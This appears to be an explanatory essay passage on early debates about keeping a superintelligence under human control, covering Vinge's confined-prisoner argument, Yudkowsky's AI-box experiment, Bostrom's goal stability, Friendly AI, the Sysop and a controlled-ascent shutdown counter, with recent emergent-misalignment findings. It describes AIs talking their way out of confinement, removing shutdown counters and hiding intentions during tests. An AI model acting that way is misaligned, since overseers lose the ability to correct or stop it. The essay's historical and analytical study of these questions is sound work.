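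The closest biological counterpart to grey goo is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems and natural predators might fail to stop such bacteria from spreading. They thought making mirror bacteria was probably at least a decade away, and recommended that nobody try unless strong evidence showed it was safe. As with grey goo, someone would have to build the bacteria deliberately but could release them by accident.

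A pandemic would be less useful to a government than Yudkowsky's nanoweapons, because it would spread to the attacker's own population. This makes a race to strike first less likely, but it does not deter a group that wants to kill as many people as possible. If the danger grows every year, that is some reason to want a trustworthy superintelligence sooner. But more capable AI can also help attackers before then, and much of the defence is already possible without it. Companies can screen orders for synthetic DNA, and governments can monitor sewage for new pathogens and stockpile protective equipment.

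## Whether a superhuman mind could be kept to human purposes

A superintelligence would protect people from engineered diseases or nanoweapons only if it wanted to or if they could force it to. Some early writers hoped to restrain it by confining it or imposing rules on it. Others hoped to give it goals that would make restraint unnecessary, though they disagreed about who should choose those goals.

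### Drexler's barriers and Vinge's prisoner

Drexler agreed that superhuman machines would come soon and would threaten the human position. According to Vinge, Drexler thought people could use these machines safely by physically confining them or building rules into them, then examining what they produced. Vinge called this Good's ultraintelligent machine "with a dose of caution" and replied that confinement was "intrinsically impractical".

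He asked readers to imagine being locked in their house with only a limited data link to jailers who think a million times more slowly. Over several years, he argued, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set the prisoner free. The table illustrates a million-fold difference in thinking speed.

| Time for the jailers | Time for the prisoner |
|---|---|
| 1 second | about 12 days |
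| 3 minutes | nearly 6 years |
| 1 hour | about 114 years |
| 1 week | about 19,000 years |

The years that Vinge's prisoner needs would pass while a jailer made a cup of tea.

This prisoner is only weakly superhuman, an ordinary human mind running very fast. Vinge expected such a mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time. Elsewhere in the essay, he wrote that a mind that never grows would resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years. At this speed, that is only a day or two of outside time, but still far longer than the escape requires.

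Strong superhumanity was harder to describe. Vinge expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate much faster than speech or writing allows, to copy and merge parts of themselves, and to make the self larger or smaller to suit a problem. Jailers can at least guess what a fast human mind might try, but they can't list the tricks of a mind that differs from theirs in kind. Vinge therefore based his case on the fast human mind, which would be easier to confine. If More was right that strong superhumanity would take years or decades to follow, jailers would also face the fast human mind first.

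Vinge's reply assumes that a prisoner mainly needs time to think, but thinking faster gives it no extra information about its jailers. If a jailer takes ten seconds to read and answer a message, the prisoner waits nearly four months of its own time, so it has few chances to try something and see how people react. Vinge's prisoner is a person and therefore understands people. A machine might understand them much less well, although a model trained on a large share of what people have written would already know a good deal about them.

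He also assumed that the jailers would act on advice they did not fully understand. They could instead accept only answers they could check, such as mathematical proofs. This would be safer but much less useful, because nobody can check advice about a war or an economy the way they can check a proof. Drexler's sealed assembler laboratories had a similar weakness, since the information that left them could be dangerous too.

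In 2002 Yudkowsky tested whether a person guarding a confined AI would agree to release it. He played the AI in text conversations with volunteers who believed that no argument would persuade them. The first two both let him out. Yudkowsky did not publish the conversations, and two games prove little, but he succeeded without thinking any faster than the volunteers.

Vinge's prisoner wants to leave, as any person would. Drexler (2018), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that people had extrapolated from human thinking because early AI was so rudimentary, and that they should now reason from existing AI systems. A program that translates a document and then stops doesn't run long enough to plan an escape, and has no obvious reason to mind being confined. But developers now also build agents that work on their own for hours, which are more like Vinge's prisoner.

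### Rules that competitors would drop

Vinge had in mind rules like the laws that Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots, the first of which forbids a robot to harm a human being. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than unrestricted ones, so competition would favour the dangerous machines, just as he expected it to defeat bans. He still found Asimov's dream of a willing servant wonderful. He imagined one with a thousand times its owner's abilities, which could satisfy every safe wish and still have 99.9% of its time free. The world would be full of "benevolent gods", though Vinge added that one of his own wishes might be to become one.

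This argument assumes that making a machine safer makes it less able, and that whoever chooses the more able machine does not bear the harm from its accidents. Sometimes both are true. Requiring a person to approve every step removes most of the advantage of a fast machine, and a military commander may drop that requirement to react sooner than the enemy. But some restraints improve the product, as training on human judgements did for chatbots.

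Vinge found a little hope in what he remembered as Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", although he couldn't find where Good had written it. Under this rule, a mind should treat its inferiors as it would like its superiors to treat it. A superintelligence might have a selfish reason to follow the rule if it expected to meet or create something greater than itself. But the greater mind would have to know how the superintelligence had treated its inferiors, and care. Vinge admitted that the benefit of following the rule was hard to express in game theory and that most of his friends did not believe in it.

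### Two views of a machine's goals in 1998

In the 1998 symposium, Bostrom and Yudkowsky gave opposite accounts of what an unrestrained superintelligence would want. Bostrom thought it would keep the values its makers gave it, unless they made a serious mistake. He rejected the idea that a sufficiently intelligent machine would "revolt" and adopt a worthier goal, and thought this was at most a law of human psychology. A machine whose sole purpose was to fill the universe with park benches could be brilliant at this and never find it silly. It would judge any proposed change of goals by the goals it already had, so it would have no reason to take up poetry if that meant fewer benches.

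For Bostrom to be right, high intelligence must be compatible with almost any goal, and makers must be able to give a machine the values they intend. The values must also survive while the machine rewrites itself. Suppose each rewrite has a small, independent chance *e* of corrupting them. They survive *n* rewrites with probability

(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

For a machine to have a 99% chance of keeping its goals through a million rewrites of itself, the chance of corrupting them in any one rewrite can be no more than about one in a hundred million. An advanced machine might manage this, since it would have a strong reason to check its work. An early one might corrupt its goals before it understood itself well enough to protect them. Stable goals also have a disadvantage, because a machine will protect mistaken goals as carefully as good ones.

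Yudkowsky did not want people to choose a superintelligence's goals. He thought moral questions probably had true answers that a superintelligence could work out, though he couldn't. He would therefore give a seed AI only the interim goal of becoming more intelligent, so that it could discover what was worth doing. He accepted that the answer might be bad for people, and warned readers that his first allegiance was "to the Singularity, not humanity".

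Yudkowsky also argued on engineering grounds that a machine with orders to "serve humans" would be safe only as long as it understood both words as its builders did. If "humans" came to mean robots, or "serve" came to mean exterminate, the machine would carry out the corrupted order. He thought a machine whose goals rested entirely on logic would fail more safely, because if its reasoning went wrong, its goals would collapse and it would stop.

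The moral argument holds only if moral truths exist and a machine that discovered them would act on them, and Bostrom saw no reason to expect that it would. The truths would also have to favour people. Yudkowsky recognised part of the risk and wrote that if morality was arbitrary, he could be "suicidally wrong". The engineering argument is not much safer to rely on, because faulty reasoning can create a harmful goal as easily as it can remove one.

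Even the interim goal of becoming more intelligent is dangerous, because a machine pursuing it has a use for every available computer and for any matter it could turn into computers. In the same comment, Yudkowsky imagined a last sunrise before the Earth and Sun became computing elements. A machine could convert them before it had learned anything about ethics.

### What *Creating Friendly AI* changed

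Less than three years later, Yudkowsky had moved much closer to Bostrom. He now wanted the builders of a machine to give it goals, and in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) he described how to build one whose actions would benefit people and not harm them, however intelligent it became.

He sided with Vinge on confinement. He thought an unfriendly superhuman AI would probably be a total loss for humanity even if its builders locked it in a basement with only a text terminal. He explained his caution with the example of a toll bridge. A cautious revenue forecaster assumes half the expected traffic, but a cautious engineer assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it heavy trucks. He thought AI builders should likewise plan for a takeoff within weeks or hours, and for a machine that has nanotechnology and can hide its thoughts.

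Yudkowsky thought rules would not help either, because a machine that no longer wanted to be friendly would already be beyond saving. Builders who force a rule on a self-improving machine need a second rule to protect the first, and eventually every gain in its intelligence becomes a threat. He wanted the machine to share the wish behind the rule. To explain why it would then keep its goals, he gave the example of Gandhi, who could have chosen to be evil but did not, because he cared about people and they would have been hurt. This is Bostrom's argument about the park benches, applied to a better goal.

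Yudkowsky's main addition was a way to handle programmers' mistakes, which he considered nearly certain. He proposed that the machine treat what its programmers tell it as evidence about the right goal rather than as the goal itself. He suggested starting with a spelling mistake. When a programmer types "You have been Fierndly" and then corrects it, the machine learns that there was an intention behind the keystrokes. Later it would learn to recognise decisions based on false facts, and eventually errors in the programmer's moral reasoning. A machine that considered only the keystrokes would have no reason to look for these errors.

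As in 1998, Yudkowsky wanted the machine to improve on its makers' ethics, but he now wanted it to start from what human minds have in common. He expected selfish wishes to mostly cancel out across humanity, since each person favours someone different, while concern for others would add up. He thought that if one child demands a whole candy bar and another proposes half each, the fair split is half each, not a compromise of three quarters and one quarter.

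This target is clearer than an unknown moral truth, but not all harmful wishes cancel out, because millions of people may hate the same minority. Yudkowsky expected the machine to ask for reasons and to reject prejudices that rested on false beliefs or arbitrary distinctions. It would then be overruling many of the people whose minds it was supposed to learn from, and they would have to trust its judgement.

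Yudkowsky also proposed a test, which Good's plan for a docile machine had lacked. In a "wisdom tournament", programmers would give a version of the AI false information, introduce bugs and shut down half its mind. If it still made the right decisions, they could trust the unimpaired version more. The test would reveal fragile goals, but it might miss a machine that knew it was being tested and hid its intentions, which Yudkowsky had told builders to assume was possible.

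Yudkowsky saw no good reason for the successful machine not to acquire its enormous power as fast as it could, because he thought the tendency to abuse power had evolved in humans and would not appear in a machine by itself. He imagined a "Sysop", an AI that would act as the operating system for all matter in the Solar System and make it physically impossible to harm people without their consent. Drexler wanted people to examine each result before using it, whereas under a Sysop people could correct a mistake only if the Sysop agreed it was one.

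### Controlled ascent

*Creating Friendly AI* also proposed a way to slow Yudkowsky's fast transition. A takeoff becomes possible when a machine has enough computing power and is good enough at rewriting its own code. Neither depends on the quality of its goals, so its abilities might develop faster than its ethics. In what Yudkowsky called a "controlled ascent", the machine would temporarily stop improving itself so that the programmers could catch up.

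He worked out how a fairly simple AI might do this. If it normally makes about 1,000 improvements to itself a day, it counts those that no programmer has approved:

1. At 50,000, it stops trying to improve itself and calls the programmers.
2. At 51,000, it saves its state and shuts down.
3. At 51,050, separate emergency code shuts it down if it hasn't already done so.

The counter limits unsupervised change more than speed, because programmers who are watching can keep approving the changes and let the AI run at full speed. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the counter would miss a takeoff that came from a few very large improvements. A more advanced AI might also notice the counter and remove it. By then, the AI would have to accept that it should stop because too much change without outside guidance could make it unfriendly.

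Yudkowsky thought every self-improving program should have such a device, however unlikely a takeoff seemed. When Lenat first ran Eurisko, an early program that revised its own rules, the only safeguard was that a takeoff was impossible. Yudkowsky contrasted this with the Manhattan Project, whose physicists had calculated whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere.

The pause could not last indefinitely, because a superintelligence would eventually be able to predict everything its programmers might say and would learn nothing by waiting for their answers. Yudkowsky doubted that any sensible set of goals could justify a permanent delay, and wrote that he would be "dreadfully, dreadfully nervous" even during a temporary one.

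A controlled ascent would also leave very few people in charge. If a project was already in the middle of a takeoff, Yudkowsky wanted it to call an adviser from his institute. He did not want the adviser to tell anyone else, even him, because he feared a worldwide panic. The public would have no say in whether to continue, although the machine was supposed to act for all of humanity.

### Evidence from current models

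None of the recent evidence concerns a mind far beyond the human. Current models are better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so research on them cannot establish whether anyone could confine the superhuman mind Vinge described. It does provide some evidence on whether developers can give a machine the values they intend.

Bostrom treated unintended values as the result of a serious mistake. When Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, the model also began to give malicious advice on unrelated subjects, which suggests that the mistake need not look serious at the time. A developer who checked only the model's code would have missed the wider change.

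The same experiment gives some support to Yudkowsky's 2001 view that a machine should look for the intention behind what its programmers typed. The malicious advice disappeared when the examples gave a legitimate reason for wanting insecure code, so the apparent purpose of the training mattered as well as its content. But GPT-4o was not built to treat its training as evidence about the right goal, or to look for its makers' errors, so his design remains untested.
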